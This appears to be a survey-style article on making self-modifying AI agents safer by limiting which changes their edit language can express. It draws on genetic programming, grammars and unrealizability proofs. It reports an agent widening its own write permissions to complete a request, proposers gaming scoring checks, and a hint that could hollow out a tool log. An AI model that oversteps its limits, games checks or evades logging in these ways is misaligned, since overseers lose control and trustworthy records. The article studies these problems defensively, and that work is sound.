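# Restricting the search space of self-modifications as a safety mechanism

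## Self-modification as search, and what it means to restrict it

In artificial intelligence, self-modification is a lasting change that a system makes to its own prompts, code, tools, memory or weights. Most systems that modify themselves today are agents built on a language model, a neural network that generates text using weights, the numbers it acquired in training. The model runs inside a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let it run commands, keep track of a long task and decide when to stop. An agent modifies itself when it rewrites its own instructions after a failed task or retrains its weights on its own output. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) count a change to the harness as a revision only if later runs load it, so an agent that only appends to a log, or shortens its history under fixed rules, has not revised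 its harness.

Improving a system in this way is a search through its possible versions. Researchers in program synthesis, the older field in which computers write programs to a user's specification, have long described their work as search too. In *Dimensions in Program Synthesis*, Gulwani (2010) separates the statement of what the user wants, the space of programs to search and the technique for searching it. He notes that a designer may restrict the space to certain operators or control structures. The same kind of limit could make self-modification safer. If the space contains no change that disables monitoring, for example, nobody has to catch such a change afterwards.

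### The loop and what it changes

A round of self-modification starts with the current version at work. The system attempts some tasks and keeps a record of its actions and their results. A proposer, which is the model or search procedure that suggests changes, reads the record and writes a candidate. A gate then accepts or rejects the candidate. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, put this in two lines. Write $A_t$ for the agent at round $t$, $\tau_t$ for the record of what it did, $f_t$ for the feedback it received and $P$ for the proposer:

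$$\widetilde{A}_{t+1} = P(A_t, \tau_t, f_t), \qquad A_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \widetilde{A}_{t+1} & \text{if the gate accepts,} \\ A_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The tilde marks a version that exists only as a proposal. The gate in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) requires that the altered code run and that the candidate do no worse than the starting harness on tasks that the search did not use. The proposer may be a separate model or the agent itself, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own source code.

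Zhou and colleagues distinguish changes to the agent from changes to its work. A coding agent that fixes a bug in a customer's program changes itself only if it keeps something from the experience and uses it later. They sort what it can keep into three layers: assets (memory, skills, tools and context), architecture (the harness and the division of labour among agents) and model weights. A change to a deeper layer influences more of the agent's later decisions and is harder to trace or undo.

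Changes to weights are the extreme case because nobody can reliably pick one lesson out of millions of altered numbers, whereas a line in a prompt can be read and deleted. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls changes to weights irreversible, which seems too strong where an operator has kept a copy of the old weights.

### What an edit language can express

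An edit language is the notation in which the proposer must write its changes. It might be a full programming language or a form with five boxes to fill in. The proposer can only propose changes that the language can express. The editable surface is the set of files, fields or parameters that a change may touch.

Let $M$ be the set of all changes that anyone could make to the system, $L$ the subset that the edit language can express, and $U$ a class of changes that the designer considers unsafe. The restriction is sound for $U$ when the two have no member in common:

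$$L \cap U = \varnothing.$$

A restriction is sound or unsound relative to a particular class of changes. The same language can be sound for "changes that switch off the log" and unsound for "changes that leak passwords". A language that can't express any changes is sound for every class, but useless.

A small example makes the definitions concrete. Take an agent with four settings:

- the number of times it retries a failed step, from 0 to 5;
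- which of three tools it may use (a shell for running commands, a web browser and a file editor), in any combination;
- a log of its tool calls, on or off;
- a hint, which is free text that the harness pastes into the model's prompt.

Ignoring the hint, there are 96 configurations, from 6 retry values, 8 combinations of tools and 2 states of the log. If the proposer's edit language has commands for the retries and the tools but none for the log, the log stays in its initial state. When it starts on, 48 configurations remain. If each change alters one setting, 12 of the other 47 configurations are one change away and the remaining 35 are two changes away. None of them has the log off, so the restriction is sound for the class of configurations with the log off, however long the series of changes runs. The versions that matter are those a system can reach through a series of changes. *On The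 Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) makes this point about learning, where the question is whether the whole reachable family of models stays statistically safe.

Restoring the hint makes the configurations too numerous to inspect. Even a hint of exactly twenty characters, made only of lower-case letters and spaces, multiplies the original 48 by about 4 × 10²⁸. A longer hint could be "Put all commands in one script, run it, then delete it." The log would still record that the agent wrote, ran and deleted a file, but if it keeps only the names of the calls, it would not show what the commands did. A modification can therefore easily defeat the log's purpose, even though none can switch it off.

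"The log is off" describes the configuration, so anyone can settle it by looking at the edit language. Whether the log is useless depends on what the agent does when it runs. The hint affects that through a model, and no one can tell from the hint's wording how the model will respond. Real edit languages also mix configuration settings with text that a model has to interpret. *PACE* (2026), a method for small language-model agents, has one interface that can alter only four fields of a prompt (role, requirements, temperature and response format) and cannot touch the program's control flow, but the role and requirements are still prose. The other interface accepts arbitrary Python and relies on checks.

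Programmers face this choice when they design data. Wayne's *Constructive vs Predicative Data* contrasts two ways to keep invalid data out of a program: let people write anything and test it (predicative), or give them rules that can build only valid items (constructive). He calls the constructive way "sound but not complete". His example is the set of two-digit numbers that contain a nine. Picking any number from 90 to 99 always gives a valid result, but it misses 19, 29 and six others.

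Constructive rules also express negations poorly, and unsafe classes are very often negations. Suppose the danger in the four-settings agent is having the shell and the browser together, because a hostile web page could then supply commands for the shell to execute. With one switch per tool, each switch is harmless alone, but the dangerous combination is two edits away. To exclude it, the designer has to change the notation so that one field takes the values "shell", "browser" or "neither", and a separate switch controls the editor. This reduces the tool combinations from 8 to 6 and the configurations from 48 to 36, but it requires the designer to identify the dangerous combination first.

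### Inexpressible, rejected or contained

A designer can limit a self-improving agent by making certain changes impossible to express, using a gate to reject them, or using a sandbox to contain their effects. People often speak of "limiting" an agent without saying which of these safeguards they mean. The three fail in different ways, largely because each depends on different knowledge.

To make a class of changes inexpressible, the designer needs to understand the notation but doesn't need to know about any particular proposal. A single argument, made before the first change, covers every change the language can express. However, the designer must describe the unsafe class in terms the notation can capture, and such a description doesn't cover the hint.

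A gate checks one candidate at a time, and how hard this is depends on what it must establish about the candidate. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, write the gate as a function $V(p,q)$ that returns 1 if candidate $q$ may replace the current agent $p$. They call it sound if it accepts only real improvements and complete if it accepts all of them, and they prove that for unrestricted programs no gate that always reaches a decision can be both. A safety gate can instead check a stricter condition. For example, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, consider a rule that every program must eventually stop. A checker can enforce this rule by accepting only programs that stop within 100 steps, although it will then reject good programs that take longer. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits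 of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, similarly defines a sound safety gate as one that accepts a change only when it has a proof that the change is safe.

A gate can in principle be as strict as an edit language. For example, *Infinity Machine*, a research agent that Ganesan (2026) built, has a self-improvement loop that edits a collection of prompts, tools, skills and procedures he calls the genome. The gate first checks which files a proposal changes. A proposal may touch only genome paths, may alter at most 12 files, and must leave the protected files identical byte for byte. The gate then compares scores and rejects the proposal if performance drops by more than 0.03 on either of two sets of tasks, or if the cost exceeds 1.5 times that of the current version. The file check gives the same guarantee as an edit language with no names for the protected files, because it depends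 only on the form of the change and its result is exact. The score comparison, however, is an estimate from a sample of tasks.

A proposer can also learn to make proposals that satisfy an estimate without having the property it is meant to measure. In the part of Ganesan's system that solves research problems, proposers gamed lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single iteration. An edit language has no score to game, so the search is instead pushed toward permitted changes that have the forbidden effect.

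The literature does not always use terms that match these distinctions. *EvoUndo* (2026) describes recoverability, the ability to undo a change, as an "explicit invariant of the search space". An invariant is a property that holds at the start and that every permitted change preserves. But the proposer in this method can write changes that cannot be undone. The method tests each proposed change on a range of states and admits those that pass. This test is a gate, and it gives assurance only for the states it covers.

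A sandbox works without any information about the change. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes an environment that restricts an untrusted application to an essential set of permissions, typically by denying it access to files or the network. The sandbox has to restrict the right effects. For example, if it has no network connection, the agent's browser setting is harmless whether it is on or off. Hamlen and colleagues analyse a related mechanism, a monitor that runs alongside a program and steps in when a violation is about to happen. The monitor can enforce rules that no advance inspection could settle, such as "never write to the boot sector of the disk", because it only has to recognise the forbidden write when the program attempts it. But it must be able to observe the event, and it may detect the violation late, so that someone has to roll back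 half-finished work. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that, for robots, rollback restores the state of the computer but does not repair a broken object.

Containment can succeed where the edit language failed. If the sandbox keeps its own record of every command the operating system executes, the troublesome hint has much less effect, because the record also includes the commands inside the script. One system can use all three safeguards. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a language model writes programs that alter its own weights. The programs can act on the model only through a fixed set of tools, the system uses a hidden set of problems to decide whether to adopt the result, and each program runs in a separate process with no network and with limits on memory and time. A sentence in the prompt that forbids a change provides none of these safeguards, because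 the model can still express the change and nothing checks or contains it.

### The trusted base

All of this assumes that the agent can change its settings only through the edit language. If the four-settings agent has a shell, and its settings are in an ordinary file that the shell can write to, the agent can turn off the log with one command, so the edit language excludes nothing.

*When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) reports a case close to this in Dispach, a runtime that gives every agent a tool for changing its own configuration. A user asked for a new file in the home directory, where the agent was not allowed to write. The agent added the home directory to its own list of permitted locations and then created the file. It could do this because the list was one of the configuration fields it could edit. The researchers responded with a rule that lets the agent edit the fields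 that give it abilities but not those that define its limits.

The trusted base is the set of parts that must work correctly, and stay unedited, for a guarantee to hold. For the small agent, these are the program that interprets edits, the code that reads the settings, the logger and whatever stops the shell from reaching them. Ganesan's rule of thumb is to put anything the agent may have a legitimate reason to change in the genome, and anything that would let it change its own grade in a kernel it cannot write to. Lin and colleagues' reason for keeping such a part fixed is that drift cannot be detected if the reference points for safety can also change. The trusted base cannot shrink to nothing. *Hyperagents* (2026), which describes a system with an unusually large editable surface, observes that every implementation has some fixed boundary, even if it is only the hardware, execution environment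 and objective.

Holding the log setting fixed removed half of the four-settings agent's configurations, but probably no ability that anyone wanted. Ruling out the shell and browser together does more harm, because the agent can no longer do tasks that need both. Some exclusions may even help. *CyberEvolver* (2026) found that an agent free to rewrite any file in its own scaffold mostly added new tools, which did not help, and almost never tried changes to its reasoning that might have. This diagnosis comes from the developers of a more structured rival. For any restriction on self-modification, we therefore need to ask which classes of unsafe change the edit language can exclude, when so much of what an agent does depends on text like the hint, and how much useful change it also excludes.

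## Typed and grammar-guided genetic programming

Genetic programming is a family of search methods that evolve computer programs. The search starts with a population of random programs, runs each one, and builds the next population by altering and recombining those that did best. John Koza gave the method its standard form in the early 1990s, and within a few years other researchers were restricting which programs the search could produce. They did this to speed up the search and weren't considering safety. Their restrictions nevertheless define an edit language, used by a proposer that makes changes at random, so the field has long experience of what an edit language can exclude by form alone.

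### Programs as trees

Genetic programming usually represents a program as a tree, with functions at the branching points and terminals (inputs and constants) at the leaves. The program `if(less-than(x, 1), x, 1)`, which returns the smaller of x and 1, has `if` at its root and three branches below it: the test `less-than(x, 1)`, the result x for when the test succeeds, and the result 1 for when it fails.

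Each program has a fitness score that measures how close its outputs come to the right ones on a set of examples. Fitter programs are more likely to become parents. Mutation replaces a random subtree of a parent with a new one, while crossover replaces it with a subtree from a second parent. The cycle repeats until some program gets every example right or time runs out.

Because the cuts are random, any subtree can end up in any slot. Crossover might produce `add(x, less-than(x, 1))`, which adds a truth value to a number. Koza therefore required closure, meaning that every function must accept any value that any function or terminal can return. A designer can achieve this with conversions, such as counting true as 1 and false as 0, and with "protected" functions, such as a division that returns 1 when the divisor is zero. Every tree then runs, although many compute something no programmer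 would write.

### Montana's types

*Strongly Typed Genetic Programming* (Montana, 1994; journal version 1995) replaced closure with types. Every terminal has a type, such as integer or Boolean, and every function has a type for each argument and for its return value.

To grow a tree, the system picks a root that returns the type required of the whole program. It then fills each argument slot with a function or terminal that returns the slot's type, and does the same for the arguments of each function it adds. Only terminals are available at the depth limit, so a slot whose type has no terminal would leave the tree unfinished. To avoid this, Montana's system works out in advance which types it can produce at each depth. When a mutation replaces a subtree, the new subtree must return the same type as the old one.

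Crossover picks a subtree in the first parent and replaces it with a subtree from the second that returns the same type. For example, the parents might be `if(less-than(x, 1), x, 1)` and `if(true, add(x, 1), 1)`. If crossover picks the test `less-than(x, 1)`, the only possible replacement is `true`, the one Boolean subtree in the second parent. If it picks the `x` in the second slot of `if`, the replacement can be `add(x, 1)` or any other integer subtree.

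The effect on the size of the search is easy to count in a tiny language with the functions `add`, `less-than` and `if` and the terminals x, 1 and `true`. Here are all the trees with at most one function:

| Root | Types ignored | Well typed, returning an integer |
|---|---|---|
| a terminal alone | 3 | 2 |
| `add` | 9 | 4 |
| `less-than` | 9 | 0 |
| `if` | 27 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 10 |

Without types, each of the three slots of `if` can hold any of three terminals, which gives 27 trees. With types, the first slot, the test, must hold `true` and the other two must each hold x or 1, which leaves four trees. Types also exclude every tree with `less-than` at its root, because `less-than` returns a Boolean.

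Suppose the task is to compute x + 1, and the untyped system counts `true` as 1. Four of the 48 trees succeed, two of them by adding `true` to x. Types exclude those two and leave ten trees, of which two succeed. The restriction therefore removes half of the correct trees but raises the chance that a randomly chosen tree is correct from 1 in 12 to 1 in 5.

The gap widens quickly with depth. If functions may be nested two deep, there are 115,203 trees when types are ignored and 702 that are well typed and return an integer. The second figure allows `if` to choose between two Booleans as well as between two integers, which requires a generic function. As the University of Ottawa's *Strongly Typed Genetic Programming*, a short introduction to the subject, explains, Montana saw that a function like `if` would otherwise need a separate copy for every type. Its first argument must be Boolean, but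 the other two can have any type as long as they share it. Writing α for the open type, the signature is

$$\text{if} : (\text{Boolean}, \alpha, \alpha) \rightarrow \alpha,$$

and the system settles α when it places the function in a tree. Montana needed this generality for his test problems, which involved matrices and lists. They were least-squares regression, the Kalman filter (a way to estimate a changing quantity from noisy measurements), and two list functions from the programming language Lisp, one that fetches the nth item and one that applies a function to every item.

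Types for values do not constrain the layout of a program. In *Evolving High-Level Imperative Program Trees with Genetic Programming*, Castle (2012) extended Montana's system with a second label for the kind of node, such as a statement or code block. This was enough to evolve programs with the loops and statement blocks of ordinary programming languages.

*Constraints in Genetic Programming* (Janikow, 1995) lists several cruder ways to handle malformed programs: discarding them and trying again, keeping the parent instead, repairing them, or penalizing their fitness. Janikow objects that penalties waste effort on programs that can never be valid and are hard to set, because a mild penalty lets invalid programs through and a harsh one can keep the search from good programs. He prefers "closed" operators, which produce only valid offspring from valid parents. If the initial population is also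 valid, every later program is valid by induction, so being well typed is a strict invariant that holds without a gate to reject invalid programs.

### Grammars

A grammar, a finite set of rewriting rules that generates exactly the permitted programs, can impose the same restriction. For the tiny language, two rules are enough:

```
int  ::= x | 1 | add(int, int) | if(bool, int, int)
bool ::= true | less-than(int, int) | if(bool, bool, bool)
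```

The vertical bars separate alternatives. Writing a program starts with the symbol `int` and continues by replacing each symbol with one of its alternatives until no symbols are left. In grammar-guided genetic programming, the system records which rule produced each subtree, and crossover swaps only subtrees that came from the same symbol. With this grammar, that restriction is the same as Montana's rule.

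Grammatical evolution, which Conor Ryan, J. J. Collins and Michael O'Neill introduced in 1998, takes a different route. It evolves plain lists of whole numbers and uses the grammar to translate each list into a program. The alternatives for each symbol are numbered from zero. The translator takes the leftmost symbol, divides the next number in the list by the number of alternatives, and uses the remainder to choose one. The list 7, 4, 8, 5, 12, 9 becomes a program like this:

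| Number | Remainder | Program so far |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 (of 4) | `if(bool, int, int)` |
| 4 | 1 (of 3) | `if(less-than(int, int), int, int)` |
| 8 | 0 (of 4) | `if(less-than(x, int), int, int)` |
| 5 | 1 (of 4) | `if(less-than(x, 1), int, int)` |
| 12 | 0 (of 4) | `if(less-than(x, 1), x, int)` |
| 9 | 1 (of 4) | `if(less-than(x, 1), x, 1)` |

Mutation can now change any number to any other, because the translator can only produce what the grammar allows. (If the numbers run out too early, some systems return to the start of the list and others give the program the worst possible fitness.) The drawback is that small edits can have large effects. For example, changing the first number from 7 to 6 makes the remainder 2, which turns the program into `add(x, x)` and leaves the last three numbers unused.

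The two rules resemble Montana's types because any grammar of this sort can be turned into the types of an ordinary programming language. *Data types as a more ergonomic frontend for Grammar-Guided Genetic Programming* (Espada, Ingelse and colleagues, 2022) gives a recipe for doing this. Each symbol on the left of a rule becomes an abstract type, and each alternative becomes a concrete type that belongs to it, with one field for every symbol the alternative contains. For example, `int` becomes an abstract type, and `add` becomes a concrete type with two fields that must each hold an `int`. The code that performs the addition stays outside the grammar.

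The motive for defining a grammar with types is that people make mistakes in grammars. Tools treat a grammar written as text as a string of characters, so they don't detect a rule that lets the plus sign join a word to a number. The designer may discover the mistake only many generations later, when the search generates a program that uses the rule. If the grammar consists of types, the ordinary type checker reports the mistake immediately. This is important for a grammar with a safety purpose, because a faulty rule would make the restriction unsound even though every test run looked fine.

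Translation in the other direction is less complete. A grammar needs a separate rule for each type a generic function handles, like the two rules for `if` above. This fails when there are infinitely many types, as with lists, lists of lists and so on. *Solving Novel Program Synthesis Problems with Genetic Programming Using Parametric Polymorphism* addresses this case because human programmers routinely use such nested types.

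### Refinement types

The grammars described so far are context-free, so the alternatives for a symbol do not depend on the rest of the program. They can require two integers but cannot, in general, require the second to be larger than the first. The designer can list the permitted pairs if the range is small, but there are already 499,500 such pairs for integers from 0 to 999.

A refinement type is an ordinary type with a condition attached, such as "an integer between 0 and 3" or "an integer greater than i". Espada and colleagues implement refinement types with small pieces of code that take over growing a subtree. To produce a pair in which j exceeds i, the code picks i first and then draws j only from the numbers above it. They contrast this with attribute grammars, an older notation that can state the same conditions but enforces them by aborting a tree that violates them. In the previous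 section's terms, refinement types make the invalid pair inexpressible rather than rejecting it.

In the four-settings agent, the designer had to merge two switches into one field to keep the shell and the browser from being on together. With a refinement type, the switches can stay separate, and the browser switch has the type "off, if the shell is on". But every operator has to respect this condition. Montana's crossover lets any Boolean replace any other, so it could switch on the shell in a configuration where the browser was already on. Refinements also make the trusted base larger, because the code that draws the values can have bugs.

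Refinements can exclude some failures that plain types allow. Montana's 1994 system leaves matrix inversion unprotected, so a well-typed program can try to invert a singular matrix, and the system has to trap the error. A type for invertible matrices would rule this out, provided the system could tell which expressions belong to it. In the extreme case, a type can state the whole specification, so that any program of that type is correct. Growing the first random tree would then require solving the whole problem, which would make evolution unnecessary.

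### What restriction did to the search

*Functional Code Building Genetic Programming* (Pantridge, Helmuth and Spector, 2022) contains the broadest comparison. In code building, evolution works on a list of genes, which a compiler turns into a well-typed tree. When a gene calls for applying a function, the compiler looks for arguments of the right types among the subtrees it has already built. If it finds none, the gene has no effect. An earlier prototype, in *Code Building Genetic Programming* (2020), had performed about as well as competing methods, but on a small set of simple problems.

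Pantridge and colleagues ran the new version 100 times on each of 14 exercises from introductory programming textbooks. They counted a run as a success only if its program also got 300 unseen examples right. For comparison they took published results for three other systems. G3P is grammar-guided, and grammatical evolution works as described above. PushGP has the least restricted syntax of the four. It keeps values of each type on a separate stack, and its instructions can stand in any order without causing a syntax or execution error. The figures are percentages of successful runs:

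| Problem | Code building | G3P | Grammatical evolution | PushGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smallest | 100 | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| mirror-image | 100 | 1 | 25 | 100 |
| number-io | 100 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| vectors-summed | 100 | 85 | 1 | 11 |
| negative-to-zero | 99 | 98 | 32 | 80 |
| median | 98 | 65 | 99 | 55 |
| vector-average | 88 | 0 | 0 | 88 |
| compare-string-lengths | 22 | 3 | 30 | 32 |
| last-index-of-zero | 10 | 24 | 13 | 62 |
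| replace-space-with-newline | 0 | 0 | – | 87 |
| small-or-large | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| count-odds | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| digits | 0 | 0 | 70 | 19 |
| for-loop-index | 0 | 25 | 0 | 2 |

Code building and PushGP have similar average success rates across all 14 problems, at 51.2 and 53.5 per cent. But code building solves six problems almost every time and never solves another five, whereas PushGP solves every problem at least occasionally. For anyone who needs a particular problem solved, those five failures matter more than the average.

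The experiment can't show whether the types caused the zeros, because the systems also differ in how they store programs and in how those programs repeat a step. Code building mostly repeats steps with functions that process a whole list at once, while the other systems use different methods. Pantridge and colleagues don't know whether the unsolved problems need larger programs or whether the search fails to reach programs that are small enough. They also left out some of the problems that had been hardest for other systems. One clear advantage of code building is that when it found a program that fitted the training examples, the program almost always worked on unseen examples too. Pantridge and colleagues suggest that this may be because code building can't produce bloated programs that memorise the examples.

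Types can make a program longer. Suppose the task is to add 1 to x only when x is less than 1. If true counts as 1, `add(x, less-than(x, 1))` does this with two functions. The shortest well-typed solution in the tiny language, `if(less-than(x, 1), add(x, 1), x)`, needs three. The same happened in the vector-average problem, where the evolved program had to convert the list's length from an integer to a decimal number before dividing by it. Types may also make a good program harder to find, when the easiest way to reach it is through an ill-typed program that already scores fairly well.

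A narrower experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the restriction. Garciarena, Mendiburu and Santana (2018), in *Towards a more efficient representation of imputation operators in TPOT*, worked with a tool that evolves machine-learning pipelines, sequences of steps that prepare data and then classify it. They wanted to evolve the choice of imputation method, which fills in missing values, along with the rest of the pipeline. In their earlier version, a pipeline that did not start with an imputation method was invalid and received a negative fitness. So many pipelines were invalid that the population soon collapsed onto the few valid ones from the first generation. The new version added a type for completed data, which only imputation methods could produce and every other step required as input.

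In 30 runs on each of nine datasets with 30 per cent of the values removed, the typed version started with higher accuracy and stayed slightly ahead. It also took considerably longer to run, because it had to evaluate every pipeline it made, while the old version skipped invalid ones with almost no computation. Janikow's complaint about penalties is therefore half right here, since they damaged the search by trapping it early, not by wasting computing time.

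A restricted language can also leave room for discovery. *Automating the Design of Multigrid Methods with Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Schmitt, 2023) presents a grammar for multigrid solvers, a class of algorithms for the equations that describe heat, waves and similar phenomena. Evolution within this grammar found solvers with structures nobody had used before, and some of them solved a very difficult wave problem on which all known multigrid cycles fail. Earlier automated methods only tuned a fixed list of settings, which Schmitt argues made it impossible to find new algorithmic patterns. His grammar covers only multigrid solvers but lets the search combine their steps freely.

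### From malformed programs to unsafe ones

A run in Pantridge and colleagues' experiment evolves 1,000 programs for up to 300 generations, so it can produce about 300,000 programs. All those that the compiler builds are well typed, although nobody inspects them and mutation does not use type information. This guarantee carries over directly to self-modification because it does not depend on what proposes the changes. It would still hold if a language model replaced random mutation, as long as the model could act only through the same compiler.

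But type errors are unusually easy to exclude. A malformed program generally crashes or scores badly, so selection would remove most of them anyway, and the restriction only makes the search more efficient. An unsafe change may well raise the score, and excluding it then pushes the search toward permitted changes with the same effect. In the conditional addition example above, types ruled out the short version but still allowed a longer one with the same behaviour. That was harmless because the designer objected only to the form, but the types would not have helped a designer who objected to the behaviour. The field's success with type errors is therefore weak evidence that a similar restriction would hold against changes that raise the score.

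Types also capture little of what a program means. Eight of the ten well-typed trees in the count fail to compute x + 1. In Janikow's example, masses in kilograms can be 1, 2 or 3 and times in seconds can be 1 or 2, so a time would fit wherever a mass is expected if only the values were checked. He therefore adds a second kind of rule, which lists the functions that may not supply a given argument. The designer has to write these rules from an understanding of the problem. The four-settings agent's hint has the type "text", so every possible hint is well typed. Proofs that a grammar contains no program with a given behaviour can go further than types, but they too need a precise statement of the behaviour.

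Evolved programs cannot delete files mostly because of the functions they are given. The textbook exercises need arithmetic, text and lists, so nobody supplies a function that accesses the disk, and no combination of the other functions can access it. This simple restriction is sound, but it also limits what the search can find. Janikow points out that a search with only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division can at best approximate a formula made of sines and cosines. An agent that has to edit files for its work cannot do without the dangerous function. Even when the set of functions looks harmless, evolved programs often exploit permitted operations in ways their designers did not foresee, as Schmitt's solvers did with welcome results.

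Garciarena and colleagues' type for completed data forces one step to come before all the others, because only that step can produce what the others need. A designer could enforce logging the same way, by giving an agent's tools an extra argument of type "receipt" and letting only the logger produce receipts. No well-typed program could then use a tool without first calling the logger, provided that each receipt worked only once and nothing else could forge one. The type would guarantee that the log has an entry for every tool use, though not that the entry is informative.

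## Grammar-constrained synthesis and proofs that a program cannot be written

Types control the form of a program but capture little of what it computes. Program synthesis pairs a grammar with a formal statement of what the program should do, so researchers can try to prove that no program in the grammar behaves in a certain way. If that behaviour is unsafe, such a proof shows that the grammar is a sound restriction against it. Researchers developed these proofs mainly to save search time, but they apply equally to an edit language.

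### Syntax-guided synthesis

In 2013, Alur, Bodik and colleagues, in *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, gave a common form to a problem that several groups had been solving separately. The user supplies a specification, which is a logical formula about an unknown function f, and a grammar for the expressions that may define f. Both draw their symbols from a background theory, such as whole-number arithmetic, which fixes what + and ≤ mean. Writing φ for the specification and L(G) for the expressions that grammar G generates, the task is to

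$$\text{find } e \in L(G) \text{ such that } \varphi(e, x) \text{ is true for every input } x.$$

The running example is a function that returns the maximum of two numbers. The specification is a formula requiring f(x, y) to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. The grammar allows x, y, 0, 1, addition, subtraction, comparison and `if`. Restricting programs to a grammar shortens the search and can also express requirements that the formula cannot. For example, someone who wants to multiply two-by-two matrices with only seven multiplications has to put that limit in the grammar, because the formula describes only the result.

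The usual way to solve such problems is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A learner guesses an expression that is right on every example collected so far. A verifier then checks the guess against the specification for all inputs at once, using a solver for logical formulas. If the guess is wrong, the verifier returns an input on which it fails, and the learner adds this input to its examples and tries again. One run for the maximum went like this:

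| Guess | Counterexample (x, y) | Value of the guess | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x` | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| `y` | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| `1` | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| `x + y` | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| `if(x ≤ y, y, x)` | none | – | – |

Each guess is right on all earlier counterexamples. For instance, `x + y` gives the maximum on the first three inputs. The learner worked through about 200 expressions in order of size but sent only these five to the verifier. When two expressions agreed on every example so far, it kept just one as a building block, so it stored only about 80. Alur and colleagues also tried a learner that replaces random subtrees, much as genetic programming does.

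The learner and verifier correspond to the proposer and gate of a self-improving agent, except that the verifier checks every input instead of estimating performance from a sample. However, if the grammar generates infinitely many expressions and none of them is correct, the learner may keep proposing candidates forever.

### Proving that there is no solution

A synthesis problem is unrealizable when no program in the grammar meets the specification. The maximum becomes unrealizable if the grammar loses `if`, comparison and subtraction and keeps only x, y, 0, 1 and addition. There are still infinitely many expressions, but four inputs are enough to rule them all out. For every expression e in this grammar,

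$$e(0,0) + e(1,1) = e(0,1) + e(1,0).$$

The equation holds for x, y, 0 and 1, and if it holds for two expressions it also holds for their sum. For the maximum, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2.

Hu, Breck and colleagues (2019) automated such arguments in *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis*. They turn the grammar into a program with a procedure for each grammar symbol. The procedure picks one of the symbol's rules arbitrarily, calls itself or other procedures to fill the slots in that rule, and computes the value of the result. Each run of this program builds one expression and evaluates it on all four inputs. The expression must be the same for every input, because a program free to use `x` for one input and `y` for another would get every answer right. The last line asserts that at least one of the four answers is wrong. If a standard program-analysis tool can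 prove that no run violates the assertion, the problem is unrealizable. The proof took half a second for the maximum.

Hu and colleagues' tool, Nope, uses the counterexample loop to find its own inputs. They tested it on 132 variants of competition problems. In most, the grammar allowed one `if` or one addition fewer than the solution needed, and in the rest it allowed only unsuitable constants. Nope proved 59 of the 132 unrealizable, in an average of 15.59 seconds, while existing solvers ran out of time on all 59. It never succeeded with more than nine inputs, however, and its running time appeared to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. It solved only one of the 30 problems with limited addition, because the others had grammars of at least 130 rules. *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (2020) raised the number proved unrealizable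 to 70 by translating the grammar into a set of equations instead.

Nope errs on the side of safety. If it runs out of time, the designer has to treat the grammar as unproven. Its reports that no solution exists are correct unless one of its component tools has a bug, so those tools belong to the trusted base.

Methods that rely on a finite list of inputs cannot prove some problems unrealizable. In an example from *Unrealizability Logic* (Kim, D'Antoni and Reps, 2022), the program must set x equal to y, but the grammar allows only chains such as "if y is 5, set x to 5; otherwise, if y is 3, set x to 3; otherwise, set x to 2". No chain works for all values of y, because each has finitely many links, but for any finite list of values, a long enough chain gives the right answer every time.

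Kim and colleagues therefore reason about the grammar directly. Their starting point is Hoare logic, a standard system for proving facts about a single program. They replace the single program with a set S and write

$$\{P\}\; S\; \{Q\}$$

to mean that if P is true beforehand, and any program in S runs and finishes, then Q is true afterwards. The proof uses induction over the grammar's rules. It assumes the claim for the smaller programs inside a rule and shows that the claim then holds for the whole.

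### A time limit

Suppose that an agent may rewrite the expression that sets the time limit for its tasks. The operator chooses a number of seconds, `cap`, which is never negative and which the agent cannot change. The edit language has three rules:

```
limit ::= cap | min(limit, limit) | half(limit)
```

The agent can write `half(cap)`, `min(cap, half(half(cap)))` and infinitely many other expressions. To prove that none of them exceeds `cap`, assume that the smaller expressions a and b inside a rule do not exceed it, and take each rule in turn:

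- `cap` is equal to `cap`.
- `min(a, b)` is at most a, which is at most `cap`.
- `half(a)` is at most half of `cap`, which is at most `cap` because `cap` is not negative. (If `cap` were −10, half of it would be −5, which is larger.)

Every expression comes from applying these rules a finite number of times, so the claim holds for all of them. In Kim and colleagues' notation, the claim is {cap ≥ 0} limit {value ≤ cap}. The agent can rewrite its limit any number of times, and the limit will never exceed the cap.

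Adding a fourth rule, `add(limit, limit)`, breaks the proof, because the sum of two limits that are each at most `cap` can be as much as twice `cap`. In this case the language really is unsafe, because with a cap of 60 seconds `add(cap, cap)` gives 120. The designer can still allow a weaker form of addition. The rule `add(half(limit), half(limit))` averages two limits, and the average is never more than the larger one, so the proof works again.

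A proof can fail even when the language is safe. Suppose the fourth rule is instead `minus(a, b)`, which returns a − b, or 0 if that is negative. No expression in this language can be negative, so subtracting one from another never gives a result above `cap`. The proof still fails because it assumes only that a and b are at most `cap`, which allows b to be −100, and subtracting −100 adds 100. Proving the stronger claim that every expression lies between 0 and `cap` solves this, because that claim rules out negative values of b and all four rules preserve it.

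Kim and colleagues meet the same difficulty with programs that start from a multiple of 6 and either add 2 repeatedly or add 3 repeatedly. The result never leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 6, but a direct induction fails because the number may no longer be a multiple of 6 after the first addition. The proof instead uses the more general claims that adding 2 keeps an even number even and that adding 3 keeps a multiple of 3 a multiple of 3.

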